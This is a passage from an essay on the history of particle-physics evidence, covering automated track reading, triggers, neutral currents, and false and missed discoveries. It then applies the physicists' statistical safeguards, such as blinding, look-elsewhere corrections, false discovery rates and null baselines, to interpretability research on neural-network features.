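Hough's view was closer to Kowarski's. In the 1962 lecture, he listed low speed, low precision and "fluctuating motivation" among people's limitations. He also saw a scientific benefit in automation, because a programmer has to spell out what recognising a pattern involves before a computer can do it, which a skilled scanner never has to do.

Hough, in *Machine Analysis of Bubble Chamber Pictures*, had already proposed a way for a machine to find a straight piece of track among scattered dots. For each dot at position (x, y), it draws a line on a second screen:

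X = x − yY

The dots (1, −2), (2, 0) and (3, 2) lie on a straight line. They produce the lines X = 1 + 2Y, X = 2 and X = 3 − 2Y, which cross at X = 2, Y = 0.5. The crossing point gives the position and slope of the original line. The machine therefore only has to find places where many lines cross, and a stray dot adds a line that usually misses those places. Hough hoped to find the tracks in a pair of photographs in under five seconds, whereas comparing individual bubbles would have taken hours or days. But early tests suggested that the equipment would have trouble with tracks that lay close together.

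### The Hough-Powell device

Hough came to CERN in 1959 and, with Kowarski's encouragement, began working with Brian Powell on a different machine. They decided to automate measuring first, because automatic scanning seemed much harder. Powell explains in *The Analysis of Track Chamber Photographs Using Flying Spot Digitizers* how their device worked.

A spot of light about 0.015 millimetres wide swept across the film some 1,500 times to cover a picture. Whenever the spot crossed something dark, the device sent the position to a computer. The computer received a long list of dark points, most of them unrelated to the event of interest, and the program had to work out which belonged together.

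For bubble-chamber film, it could not do this alone. A person first scanned the film, chose the events and marked three rough points on each track. The computer drew a curve through the three points and kept only the dark points close to it. The device then did the precise measuring without waiting for the operator. Powell's results show how much the speed depended on the kind of film:

| Experiment | Type of film | Speed per hour | What people supplied for the film |
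|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering of pions by protons | Spark chamber | 1,200 pictures | No selection or marking |
| Production of neutral K mesons | Spark chamber | 120 events | A list of pictures with events, and roughly where the tracks met |
| Collisions producing four charged particles | Bubble chamber | 70 events | The events, and three points on each track |

On several thousand spark-chamber pictures, the computer and human scanners agreed about 92% of the time on which pictures to keep. Many of the disagreements involved sparks too faint for the device to detect reliably.

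The team compared 691 bubble chamber events that both the device and people had measured. The results differed for 23 events. The device was wrong in 11 cases, people were wrong in 7, and 5 remained unresolved. The difference between 11 and 7 is too small to tell which was more reliable. Because people had chosen all 691 events, the comparison also could not show which events either would have missed while scanning.

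Powell acknowledged this risk. If a reference mark lay just outside the program's search region, the program would report only that it had found nothing, so a reader could not tell a near miss from an empty picture.

McKinney writes that automation eventually prevailed because people could not have kept up with millions of data points a year. But in the mid-1960s it had mainly taken over measuring. Powell thought it too soon to expect computers to select any but the simplest bubble-chamber events. Alvarez's group also automated heavily, and by 1969 it was measuring about 1.5 million events a year with only a modest increase in staff. Berkeley had also begun working on programs to select events without human help. Some film was never fully analysed. *Old data, new insights*, from the UK's Science and Technology Facilities Council, describes a project to digitise old bubble-chamber pictures,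 some of which may never have been seen.

### Triggers

Reading spark-chamber film was easier to automate partly because physicists had already done much of the selecting before they took a picture. They used a trigger, which might take a picture only if counters A and B responded and counter C did not. With A and B on either side of a target and C where undisturbed particles would leave, this trigger selected particles that changed direction in the target.

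Counters can trigger a spark chamber because a passing particle leaves charged atoms behind for a moment, which gives the counters time to respond before the high voltage produces the sparks. In a bubble chamber, physicists have to lower the pressure before the particle arrives, so a signal from the particle comes too late. In 1952, Glaser wanted a chamber in which interesting cosmic rays would trigger their own photographs, but twenty years later, bubble-chamber physicists were still only hoping for an electronic trigger.

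A trigger saves film and labour, but an event that fails it leaves no record. When a scanner overlooks an event on film, someone else can still find it years later. A trigger also cannot pick out an event that nobody thought to describe, just as a detector for a neural network cannot flag a property that nobody has labelled.

Logic physicists accepted this partly because they wanted to control the experiment while it was running. A bubble-chamber team could take hundreds of thousands of pictures and wait a year or two to learn what was in them. With counters, physicists could see a problem the same day and correct it.

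Triggers also blur the line between the two traditions. In 1932 and 1933, Blackett and Giuseppe Occhialini used counters to trigger cloud chamber photographs. Hughes cites this as evidence that Galison divides the traditions too sharply. Rochester and Butler's chamber also had a trigger, so their two photographs of V-shaped tracks, a major success of the image tradition, were taken only when a circuit responded to the right particles.

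### Electronic pictures

In particle physics, the image and counting traditions existed side by side, and the lead changed several times. Around 1930, counters seemed about to take over, but cloud chambers and emulsions came back after the Second World War, and bubble chambers dominated the 1950s and 1960s. Bubble-chamber physicists also relied on statistics. They found many short-lived particles as bumps in histograms of thousands of events, though they could still go back and look at each picture behind a bump.

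The traditions merged in the 1970s, when cheaper electronics allowed physicists to make detailed pictures without film. At the same time, new accelerators collided two beams head-on, which scattered particles in all directions, so physicists built detectors that surrounded the collision point.

The Mark I detector at Stanford, built with Berkeley, helped to discover the J/psi particle in 1974. It used spark chambers with wires in place of plates, so electronics could record where the sparks occurred. A trigger first selected which events to keep. A computer then grouped the signals that belonged to the same particle and drew its path. The picture looked like a bubble-chamber photograph, but such detectors build images from thousands of "individually meaningless measurements", according to a review of Galison's book in American Scientist (1998). The image is therefore only as reliable as the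 software that joins the measurements, and it cannot show an event that the trigger rejected.

As laboratories closed their bubble-chamber groups, the members joined electronic experiments and brought their standards of proof with them. Martin Perl, who had worked with bubble chambers, searched data from the Mark I detector for single, especially convincing examples of a new particle, the tau lepton. The electronic teams also adopted the large, specialised organisation of the bubble-chamber laboratories, which many physicists who used electronic detectors had disliked.

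Physicists kept using golden events as arguments after electronics replaced film, so Oddly Influenced's conclusion that the logic tradition basically won is true of the equipment but not entirely of the arguments. In 1983, a team at CERN announced the W particle, which carries the weak nuclear force, with computer-drawn pictures of individual collisions. According to Galison, the W and Z discoveries that year were the first time physicists presented a single electronic event to the wider field as sufficient proof that a particle exists. They had to pick a handful of such events out of a background of billions.

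## Discoveries that physicists missed or imagined in each tradition

A few electronic pictures were enough to establish the W particle in 1983, but similar evidence misled UA1, one of the same CERN teams, a year later. UA1 published six collisions that seemed to contain the top quark, with a mass of about 40 GeV. According to Demortier (2008), in *Real, False and Missed Discoveries in High Energy Physics*, background had a 3 in 10,000 chance of producing such an excess. A second CERN team could not confirm the result. Two American experiments found the top quark in 1995, and its mass is about 172 GeV.

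The search for neutral currents allows the closest comparison of pictures and counts, because two teams worked on it at the same time, one with a bubble chamber and one with an electronic detector.

### Neutral currents in photographs

Neutrinos have no electric charge and rarely interact with matter. When one strikes a nucleus, it usually turns into a muon and knocks out a shower of hadrons, the family of particles that includes protons, neutrons and pions. Physicists call this a charged current. In a neutral current, the neutrino stays a neutrino and leaves undetected, so the only visible sign is a shower without a muon.

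In the 1960s, almost nobody expected to see a neutral current. *How the first neutral-current experiments ended* (Galison, 1983) traces this to several earlier results. Neutral currents should have caused certain decays of K mesons, but some of these decays were rarer than one in a million. A CERN bubble-chamber group had reported that neutral currents in neutrino collisions were at most 3% as common as the corresponding charged ones. The K-meson results were correct, but physicists later learned that they concern a different kind of neutral current. The 3% limit was wrong, and the group withdrew it in 1970.

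Some of the early limits on neutral currents may have been too low because of how physicists compared energies. In a charged-current event, they could add the muon's energy to that of the hadrons. In a neutral-current event, the neutrino carries off a similar share of the energy undetected, so the event comes from a more energetic neutrino than a charged-current event with the same visible energy. Because more energetic neutrinos are rarer, comparing events at equal visible energy makes neutral currents look rarer than they are.

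Others had ignored the evidence. In the early 1960s, Leon Lederman, Melvin Schwartz and Jack Steinberger were looking for muons in the experiment that later won them a Nobel Prize. According to Demortier, they also recorded some odd events without muons, which they privately called "crappers".

CERN's Gargamelle, a very large bubble chamber, recorded similar events in 1971. The physicists classified them as "neutron stars", meaning star-shaped sprays of particles from a neutron hitting a nucleus. One of them, J. P. Vialle, later recalled noticing straight away that the events were too energetic for that explanation, but neutral currents were a low priority and the planned programme continued.

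The label was reasonable because neutrinos also struck the magnets and the floor around the chamber and released neutrons there. A neutron leaves no track, so if one entered the chamber and hit a nucleus, nobody could distinguish the event from a neutral current by studying a single photograph, however closely.

In 1971, Gerard 't Hooft proved that a theory by Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam, which requires neutral currents, could give consistent predictions. This result made the photographs interesting. Theorists explained it to the Gargamelle physicists that November, and the search began in January 1972.

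The team now had to work out how many of the showers came from neutrons. In some photographs, a neutrino produced a muon and also released a neutron, which then made a second shower in view of the camera. These "associated events" gave the physicists a way to estimate the neutrons whose origin they could not see. Suppose that a neutron released inside the chamber has an average chance p of hitting something before it leaves. If neutrons enter the region at the same rate as they escape from it, then:

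B / A = (1 − p) / p

Here A is the number of associated events and B is the number of neutron showers with no visible origin. If p were 0.6, ten associated events would imply about seven such showers. Older chambers were too small for this method, because most neutrons crossed them without hitting anything. Even after allowing for complications, such as neutrons that release further neutrons, the team found that neutrons could explain at most 20% of the excess.

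By March 1973, the physicists had 130 neutral-current candidates and 551 charged currents from neutrinos, and 83 neutral-current candidates and 191 charged currents from antineutrinos. Each count depended on judgement. At meetings, the physicists looked at large prints of the candidates and rejected those with a possible muon, a cosmic ray or a track that had entered from outside.

In January 1973, a scanner in Aachen classified an unusual track as a muon with a photon. A research student checking the scanners' work recognised it as an electron. A neutrino seemed to have struck the electron and remained a neutrino, which is a neutral current interaction with very little background. Helmut Faissner, who led the Aachen group, called the picture a "Bilderbuch" (picture-book) example. It persuaded many colleagues to make neutral currents a priority, but the team still studied other explanations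 for almost seven months before publishing it.

Gargamelle's physicists announced their discovery on 19 July 1973, about two years after the first puzzling photographs. They hurried at the end because they had heard that an American team was close behind. At least one member, Donald Cundy, did not think the paper was convincing enough yet.

### Neutral currents in an electronic detector

The American team's Experiment 1A (E1A), at Fermilab near Chicago, had a target that measured the energy of the hadron shower, with spark chambers between its sections. Thick blocks of iron and more spark chambers stood behind the target. Muons easily pass through iron that stops most hadrons, so the team counted a track beyond the iron as a muon.

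The original trigger required a muon to reach the iron section, so it would have discarded every neutral current event. Weinberg telephoned Carlo Rubbia, one of the team's leaders, and urged him to look for events without muons. The team added a second trigger that responded to energy in the target.

The physicists saw events without muons almost as soon as the new trigger was in place, and these numbered more than 30% of the events with muons. Alfred Mann, one of the experiment's leaders, recalled that neutral currents were "the last conclusion we came to". The physicists first suspected that muons were escaping through the sides of the target. They simulated how often this should happen, subtracted those events and got a ratio of neutral to charged currents of 0.42 ± 0.08. More data lowered it to 0.29 ± 0.09.

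The paper's referees disagreed with the team about how strong this evidence was. The ratio is 3.2 times its uncertainty. The team reported an effect of 5.2 standard deviations because it had calculated how often so high a ratio would occur if neutral currents did not exist, rather than how precisely the ratio is known.

Mann and David Cline, the third leader, distrusted the correction for escaping muons and rebuilt the detector to catch more of them. They moved a muon detector closer to the target, which meant replacing about four feet of iron in front of it with a 13-inch steel plate. The plate let through more hadrons than they realised, and these looked like muons.

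A simplified example with round numbers shows how this could hide the effect. Suppose there are 1,000 charged currents and 100 neutral ones, and the detector misses 15% of muons:

1. The 150 charged currents with missed muons and the 100 neutral currents make 250 events without a detected muon.
2. In 30% of these, a hadron gets through the steel, so the team counts 75 of them as having muons.
3. The team records 175 events without muons and 925 with them.
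4. If it corrects only for missed muons, it estimates 925 / 0.85 ≈ 1,088 charged currents, which leaves 12 neutral ones instead of 100.

The real team knew about the problem, but in October 1973 it estimated that 13% of hadrons got through, less than half the eventual figure, and the neutral currents seemed to disappear. By November, it had drafted a paper reporting a ratio of 0.05 ± 0.05 and a letter telling the Gargamelle team that the effect was not there.

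They sent neither, partly because Fermilab's director advised them to wait, but Rubbia took a copy of the letter to CERN. CERN's director general then cross-examined the Gargamelle physicists, who were shaken but stood by their result.

One attempt to check the Fermilab result made the error worse. Mann and William Ford concentrated on events near the back of the target, where the fewest muons would escape, but hadrons from those events were also the most likely to reach the muon detector.

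On 13 December, Cline wrote to colleagues, "At present I don't see how to make these effects go away." Five of 20 candidates showed no sign of a muon leaving at a wide angle. A few days later, three members of the team finished a careful study of the hadrons, which raised the ratio to between 12% and 15%. E1A published both its original result and the new one in the spring of 1974. Other physicists joked that the team had discovered "alternating neutral currents", but several more experiments confirmed the effect that year.

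The Gargamelle bubble chamber gave the right answer first, but its main evidence was statistical, because no single picture of a shower could rule out a neutron as the cause. At Fermilab, Cline worked with electronic detectors but looked for individual "gold-plated" events, as he had when he worked with bubble chambers, and distrusted simulations.

Expectation affected both teams too. Cline had spent much of his career showing how rare neutral currents were in K-meson decays, and Galison says the error lasted partly because the Wisconsin group was finding what it expected. From April 1973, the goal of Gargamelle's physicists was to justify a number that agreed with the Weinberg-Salam theory. They were right, but wanting to confirm a theory is no safer than wanting to refute it. Having several subgroups estimate the neutron background in different ways protected them better.

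### A single track from a balloon

A magnetic monopole would be a particle with only one magnetic pole. Paul Dirac developed the quantum theory of such particles in 1931. By 1975, physicists had looked for them in cosmic rays, ocean sediment and lunar rock, according to *Mixed reception for magnetic monopole announcement*, a Physics Today report from that year.

The announcement concerned one particle that passed through a stack of detectors on a balloon in 1973. The stack contained photographic film, a nuclear emulsion and 33 sheets of Lexan plastic. A heavy particle damages the plastic, and a caustic solution eats away the damaged part, leaving a mark that people can examine under a microscope. Time's *Bring It Back Alive* credits two technical assistants, Julie Teague and Walter Wagner, with spotting the track.

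In *Evidence for Detection of a Moving Magnetic Monopole*, Price, Osborne and colleagues (1975) ruled out known nuclei to argue that the particle was a monopole. The damage a nucleus does depends on Z/β, its charge divided by its speed as a fraction of the speed of light. A nucleus slows down as it passes through the stack, so the damage should increase from sheet to sheet unless the nucleus is moving too fast to slow much. The damage in the Lexan was heavy and roughly constant. A fast nucleus would have needed a charge of at least 125 to cause it, more than any known nucleus has. But the emulsion indicated that the particle was moving at only about half the speed of light. A monopole would fit both observations, because the damage it does depends much less on speed.

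This reasoning required all three kinds of detector to be accurate for a particle unlike any that physicists had measured with them. It also depended on a nucleus staying whole, but a nucleus that lost some of its charge in collisions as it slowed could have kept Z/β roughly constant.

Other physicists criticised the claim at once. The team then measured about 200 ordinary nuclei that had left tracks in the same stack, to check how the detectors responded. *Further Measurements and Reassessment of the Magnetic-Monopole Candidate* (Price, Shirk and colleagues, 1978) reported the results and still found that the track matched no known nucleus. By then the team was defending a weaker claim. *Status of the evidence for a magnetic monopole*, a technical report on the same track, concedes that the results "cannot be proved to have been produced by a monopole".

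Nobody has confirmed a monopole since, so the track remains an unsupported discovery claim. Nobody can repeat the event to show exactly what went wrong, and physicists can't tell from a single event whether it is a discovery or has another explanation that nobody has thought of. Rochester and Butler's photographs of V-shaped tracks were in a similar position for two years, until other physicists found more.

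### A particle that the counters blurred or rejected

In 1968, Lederman's group at Brookhaven studied pairs of muons produced in collisions. The physicists measured each muon's direction and how far it travelled through dense material, then calculated the mass of a particle that could have produced the pair. The number of pairs fell as the mass rose, except for a broad shoulder near 3 GeV.

The J/psi particle, discovered in 1974, has a mass of about 3.1 GeV and often decays into a pair of muons. Demortier notes that the Brookhaven apparatus could measure masses near that value only to within about 1 GeV. If 100 J/psi particles decay and physicists plot the measured masses in bins 0.02 GeV wide, a typical error of 0.02 GeV puts about 38 of them in the central bin, which makes a sharp peak. With a typical error of 1 GeV, the central bin gets fewer than one, and the rest spread over more than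 a hundred other bins.

The physicists did see the shoulder. Some theorists attributed it to a familiar kind of particle, and others explained it without any new particle. Nobody could have chosen between these explanations by studying the plot more carefully, because the measurements had lost the information needed to tell them apart. The discovery came six years later, from experiments with much better resolution.

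Experiments at CERN's Intersecting Storage Rings, which collided two beams of protons from 1971, also missed the J/psi. They did not record most of the evidence, whereas the Brookhaven experiment had recorded it in blurred form. Some of the CERN experiments were looking for energetic electrons, which the J/psi also produces, but the collisions created far more energetic pions than expected, and these swamped the triggers. Physicists raised the minimum energy for recording a particle, which also excluded typical electrons from the J/psi.

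### Histograms judged by eye

Bumps in histograms fall between the two traditions, because the data were counts but physicists judged them by eye. People easily see bumps that mean nothing. Barlow (2025), in *A History of Disasters*, shows an audience a plot, asks how many peaks it has and then reveals that it has none. In a plot of 100 bins with only random variation, there is a 63% chance that at least one bin reaches a level that a given bin would reach only 1% of the time.

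Rosenfeld (1968), in *Are There Any Far-Out Mesons or Baryons?*, estimated how many false bumps the whole field should produce in a year:

- Physicists measured about 2 million events a year, each with an average of 17 combinations of particles whose joint mass they could plot. That made about 35 million masses.
- A typical histogram held 2,500 masses, so there were roughly 15,000 histograms.
- Each histogram offered at least ten places where a random fluctuation could pass for a particle, or 150,000 in all.

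A fluctuation of four standard deviations happens by chance about once in 32,000 tries, so physicists should expect four or five a year, along with about 200 of three standard deviations. The least certain assumption in this estimate is that each histogram has ten places where a fluctuation could appear. Rosenfeld thought the true figure was between 10 and 100 and used the lowest value, so the real total could have been ten times as high.

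*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) points out that this calculation treats the whole community's output as one search. A team that has made only one histogram may think a bump in it is very unlikely to be chance, but readers see only the bumps that teams chose to publish.

Rosenfeld compared the estimate with published claims of "far-out" mesons, which could not consist of one quark and one antiquark as ordinary mesons do, and found about as many claims as chance alone would produce. Some claims also looked more independent than they were. A CERN group's second paper on a possible particle omitted the conflicting evidence and used events that Rosenfeld had already included in an earlier review.

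A physicist can also make a bump look stronger without changing the data, and Rosenfeld wrote that "all it takes is a little enthusiasm". The bump's significance depends on how many events to expect without a new particle. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) explains that physicists estimated this number from the bins on either side. Suppose the correct expectation is 100 events and the bump has 130. The typical fluctuation, or standard deviation, is √100 = 10, so the excess of 30 is three standard deviations. Someone who draws the background curve slightly low, at 90, gets an excess of 40 and a standard deviation of about 9.5, which raises the result to 4.2 standard deviations.

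Rosenfeld reports that physicists often repeated the mistake from the first trial of Alvarez's GAME program, choosing one of the artificial histograms as the most surprising instead of the one with the supposed particle. But the test does not measure how often people overlook real particles, because nobody knew for certain which bumps in the real data came from particles.

### The split A2 and the pentaquark

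Chance cannot explain every false peak. In 1967, a CERN group studied the A2, a meson with a mass of about 1,300 MeV, by firing pions at protons. The group measured the proton that came out and calculated the mass of everything else. The histogram should have had one smooth peak, but it had a narrow dip in the middle, as if the A2 were two particles. The dip was six standard deviations deep, which happens by chance about once in a billion tries, or once in several thousand years at Rosenfeld's rate of 150,000 tries a year.

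A second CERN experiment also reported the dip, and some bubble-chamber groups found weaker signs of it. By 1970, the only publicly available result that directly contradicted it came from a Berkeley bubble chamber with somewhat better resolution. More contrary results followed. According to Stone's *Pathological Science*, nobody mentioned the split at the field's 1972 conference, five years after the first claim.

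The best clue to the cause comes from a physicist on the second CERN experiment, who told Stone, "Whenever we didn't see the dip during a run we checked the apparatus". They always found something wrong. Stone asked whether they had also checked it when they did see the dip, and the physicist did not answer.

Every fault the physicists found in runs without a dip may have been real. But if runs with a dip contain as many faults and nobody looks for them, the remaining data will be biased towards a dip. Suppose there is no real dip, and physicists keep only the runs in which chance produces one. The average dip in those runs is about 0.8 standard deviations deep. Combining n such runs raises its significance to about 0.8 × √n standard deviations, or about six for 56 runs. Auditors of a neural network would introduce the same bias if they rechecked only the neurons that a tool had labelled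 tangled.

The other groups probably added to the error by what they chose to publish. Stone guesses that groups without a dip held back their results because they had less data or poorer resolution, while those with a slight dip tried different selections of events until they could publish it. Demortier quotes the physicist S. J. Lindenbaum, who called this a bandwagon effect.

A bandwagon can also lead physicists to assign the wrong properties to a real particle. In 1977, a group in Hamburg reported a meson called the F from a handful of events, with a mass of about 2,020 to 2,030 MeV. A CERN experiment then found weak signals near 2,020 MeV, and in 1980 physicists photographed one decay in an emulsion and measured 2,017 ± 25 MeV. In 1983, the American experiment CLEO found a clear peak of about 104 events at 1,970 MeV, and others quickly confirmed it. Stone, who worked on CLEO, recalls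 that colleagues would not believe the new value until he explained what might have gone wrong in each earlier experiment. The earlier pictures and counts had seemed to support each other, but the physicists who interpreted the results after 1977 already knew what mass to expect.

The same thing happened with the pentaquark, a particle made of four quarks and one antiquark. In 1997, theorists predicted one with a mass of about 1,530 MeV. In 2003, a Japanese experiment reported a peak with a significance of 4.6 standard deviations, and the CLAS experiment in Virginia reported one with a significance of 5.2. Many other groups then reported peaks too.

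In 2006, CLAS repeated its measurement with much more data and found no peak. It also made a better estimate of the background in its first experiment, meaning the number of events expected without a pentaquark. This reduced the significance of the same events from 5.2 to 3.1 standard deviations. A fluctuation of 5.2 standard deviations has a probability of about one in ten million, and one of 3.1 about one in a thousand.

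The masses reported in the confirmations differed by about 30 MeV, though the supposed pentaquark should have had a very narrow peak, so many of the experiments could not have been measuring the same thing. In 2015, physicists at another CERN experiment did discover pentaquarks, but these were heavier and made of a different combination of quarks.

Experiments can also agree by chance. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) gives the example of a bump at 750 GeV that appeared in the data from two large CERN experiments, with significances of 3.9 and 3.4 standard deviations. It disappeared with more data.

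### Errors of method and errors of expectation

Some of these errors would have misled anyone who used the same apparatus, while others needed physicists who already had an answer in mind.

| Case | Evidence | Error | Time to correction | Weakness in the method | What physicists expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gargamelle's first events | Pictures | Missed discovery | About 2 years | Neutrons leave no track | No neutral currents |
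| Monopole | Picture | Unconfirmed claim | About 3 years to the team's reassessment | Only one event | A monopole, if no known nucleus fitted |
| Rebuilt E1A | Counts | Missed discovery | About 2 months | Hadrons counted as muons | No neutral currents, for some of the team |
| Brookhaven muon pairs | Counts | Missed discovery | 6 years | Poor resolution | No particular particle |
| Storage Rings | Counts | Missed discovery | Until others found the J/psi in 1974 | Trigger set too high | Fewer energetic pions |
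| Split A2 | Histogram | False discovery | About 5 years | Uneven checks of the runs | A dip |
| Pentaquark | Histogram | False discovery | 3 years | Background set too low | A peak near the predicted mass |

The two failures to find the J/psi are the clearest errors of method. An unbiased observer at Brookhaven would still have had a resolution of 1 GeV, and one at the Storage Rings still could not have examined events that the trigger had rejected. The split A2 is closer to an error of bias. The apparatus could measure the A2 well enough, but the physicists questioned it only when it produced a result they did not want.

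The neutral-current errors arose partly because neutrons in the bubble chamber and hadrons behind the steel plate looked like something else, and partly because the physicists' expectations affected how long they accepted the first explanation. The monopole claim is harder to classify because nobody has established what left the track.

Expectations could mislead physicists in either tradition, and counting gave little protection when a person did it. Around 1930, Bergen Davis and Arthur Barnes of Columbia University reported that alpha particles captured electrons at certain exact voltages. Barnes counted faint flashes on a screen in a dark room. Irving Langmuir, a visiting chemist, had an assistant switch the voltage on and off in a random order. Barnes still got the expected results, but Langmuir noticed that Barnes could see the assistant sit back whenever the voltage was off. Once the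 assistant pretended to adjust the voltage every time, the counts were no longer related to it. Davis and Barnes later repeated the experiment with a Geiger counter, could not confirm the effect, and published a retraction.

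## Checks that combine inspection with statistics

Langmuir exposed the error in Barnes's counts by hiding from him when the voltage was on. Particle physicists later made such concealment routine and added other checks against chance patterns. Most of these checks have counterparts in interpretability, but researchers use them unevenly, and some work differently on a neural network.

### Hiding the answer

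In a blind analysis, physicists settle every step of a measurement before they see the result. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* gives an early example. F. G. Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, and his result depended on the angle between the electron source and the detector. He asked a machinist to choose an angle near 340 degrees, and measured it exactly only after finishing the rest of the analysis.

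Blinding prevents a bias that researchers can easily introduce in good faith. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* explains that when a result disagrees with theory, physicists look for a bug, usually find one, and stop looking once the result agrees, so any bugs that push the result towards the theory stay in. Roodman suspects that this happens, and points to a set of B-meson lifetime measurements that agreed so closely that chance would produce such agreement only 1.5% of the time.

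In a search for a rare decay, physicists can hide all the events in the region where the decay would appear until they have fixed their selection rules. For a precise measurement, they can hide the number itself. The KTeV experiment, which measured a small asymmetry between matter and antimatter, had its software display this instead of the result:

displayed value = (1 or −1) × true value + C

The software chose the sign and the constant C at random and hid both. Suppose the sign is −1, C is 0.0050 and the result so far is 0.0020. The physicists see 0.0030. If they correct an error and the result rises to 0.0022, they see 0.0028, so they know the size of the change but not its direction. KTeV revealed the true value one week before announcing it. According to *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020), an analysis is fully blind only if the collaboration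 accepts the result after that point without changing any step.

These methods require physicists to know what to hide. Roodman says that a search for a new particle of unknown mass is harder to blind because the bump could appear anywhere, although such searches may be the most vulnerable to bias. Most interpretability research has the same difficulty. One solution is to develop the method on part of the data and then apply it unchanged to the rest. Chen did this with one of the rules that pass fuzzing tests without reading the explanation. Chen found the rule after looking at the data, and it scored 90.5% on the first 500 GPT-2 features. Chen then left the rule unchanged, preregistered a test and got 90.2% on 500 new features, so hindsight had barely inflated the first score.

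*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules language models retain during training, comes even closer to using a hidden box. The researchers recorded their predictions before the relevant data existed or before they had read it. They also trained three extra networks for a later replication and did not evaluate, inspect or plot them. They had set seven conditions in advance for counting a hypothesis as false, and the results met two of them.

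*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues, despite some researchers' doubts, that registering predictions is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because the low cost removes the main obstacle to trying many versions and reporting the best. If there is no effect and each version has a 5% chance of appearing to show one, an agent that tries 20 independent versions has a 64% chance of at least one apparent success. The paper recommends that researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried first.

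### Five sigma and the number of places searched

Physicists usually require a significance of five standard deviations, or five sigma, to announce a new particle. Background alone exceeds this at any one place in the data about once in 3.5 million tries. Rosenfeld recommended a threshold of about this size in 1968, when nobody could calculate how searching in many places affected an individual result.

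Physicists can now explicitly correct for having searched in many places. In 2012, the ATLAS experiment at CERN found a bump from the Higgs boson with a significance of 5.9 sigma at one mass. But ATLAS had searched masses from 110 to 600 GeV, and *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* reports that allowing for this range made a chance bump about 100 times as likely and reduced the significance to 5.1 sigma. The review also says physicists must state where they could have looked.

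Suppose a researcher tests all 262,144 features of an SAE for a link with deception, and none of them has such a link. With a threshold of p below 0.001, about 262 features will pass by chance. At five sigma, the expected number is about 0.08. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the acceptable chance of any false positive by the number of tests. For a 5% chance, each feature needs p below 0.05 / 262,144, or about 0.0000002, which is slightly stricter than five sigma. For the 5 million features of the Qwen model, five sigma would be too lenient, because about 1.4 features would pass by chance.

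A strict threshold also rejects real features. The table assumes that 1,000 of the 262,144 features are linked to deception and that their average significance in the test is four sigma, with the usual random variation.

| Threshold | False features reported | Real features found, out of 1,000 | Share of reports that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05 | 13,057 | 991 | 93% |
| p below 0.001 | 261 | 819 | 24% |
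| p below 0.0003 | 79 | 716 | 10% |
| Five sigma | 0.07 | 159 | Under 0.1% |

The second row shows why a p-value should not be read as the probability that there is no effect, a mistake that Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) warn against in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*. Each reported feature has a p-value below 0.001, but about a quarter of the reports are false.

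Someone who plans to announce a single "deception feature" should use the last row. But a researcher who will retest every reported feature can accept 79 false ones to find 716 real ones. The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported features that are false, and statisticians have methods for setting the threshold to keep it below a chosen level.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied one of these methods to features in a small language model. It gives every feature an artificial partner, called a knockoff, which has the same pattern of correlations with the other features but is generated without using the labels. A classifier then learns to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using both sets:

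W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

If a feature has no link with the labels, W is equally likely to be positive or negative, so we can estimate how many of the strongly positive values are false by counting the strongly negative ones. With a target of at most 10% false selections, Enkhbayar selected the 129 features whose W was at least 0.158. This cutoff meets the target only if at most 11 features have a W of −0.158 or below, since (1 + 11) / 129 is just under 10%.

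Enkhbayar tested 512 features and concluded that the 75% not selected were noise or spurious correlations. The test cannot show this, because some of these features may have a link to sentiment that is too weak to detect, and others may represent something unrelated to sentiment. The 512 were also the most active of 32,768 features, so rare ones were never tested. The 10% guarantee assumes that the knockoffs imitate the real features accurately, but Enkhbayar generated them from bell curves, which are a poor match for features that are often exactly zero.

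Even a perfect list of features linked to a behavior may not reveal which of them cause it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) selected features with a method that controls the false discovery rate, then switched them off. In one example, a Gemma model completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed this, but switching off the 23rd raised it to 40.3%. The researchers chose this example afterwards, but their overall results were similar. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, predictions based on how each feature varied with the output got the direction of the effect right in only 17% to 35% of cases. This is probably partly because they used only the last token, so they implied no change for features active only on earlier tokens. Predictions based on the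 gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change, were right in 91% to 97% of cases.

### Random networks as simulated background

Physicists also check a search by running the whole search on artificial data that contain no new particle. Alvarez's group did this to test people's judgement of histograms. Symmetry's *New discovery or just another bump* describes physicists who pinned real and artificial histograms to a lounge wall and asked visitors to tell them apart. Nobody could, although some of the real bumps later proved to be new particles.

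A computer can run such a test on a whole search at once. Physicists on CDF, an experiment at Fermilab, searched 5,036 mass distributions for bumps. Their program repeated the whole search on artificial data sets and kept only the most significant bump from each, so they could see how often chance alone produced a bump as significant as the best real one. An interpretability researcher could do the same by shuffling the labels of the texts a hundred times and recording the highest score among all 262,144 features each time. If the best real score is higher than all hundred, it is unlikely to be due only to the number of features searched.

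*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research should routinely use such null baselines. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was standard at the time did not correct for the number of spots tested in the salmon's brain, so it found some that seemed to respond. Similar errors occur in interpretability. Saliency maps can look convincing on a random network, and explanations of SAE features can score about as well on a random network as on a trained one.

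The proposed test applies the same method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, then calculates:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100 copies, it is 0.0099. Reaching five sigma, the physicists' standard, would take about 3.5 million copies. The test is therefore practical for checking a few important claims at an ordinary standard of evidence, but not for checking every feature at five sigma.

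The researchers tried it on detectors for three properties, with 100 random copies each time:

- **Sentiment in film reviews.** Detectors on every layer of a trained BERT did much better than guessing. None did significantly better than detectors on random copies.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers of BERT beat the random copies.
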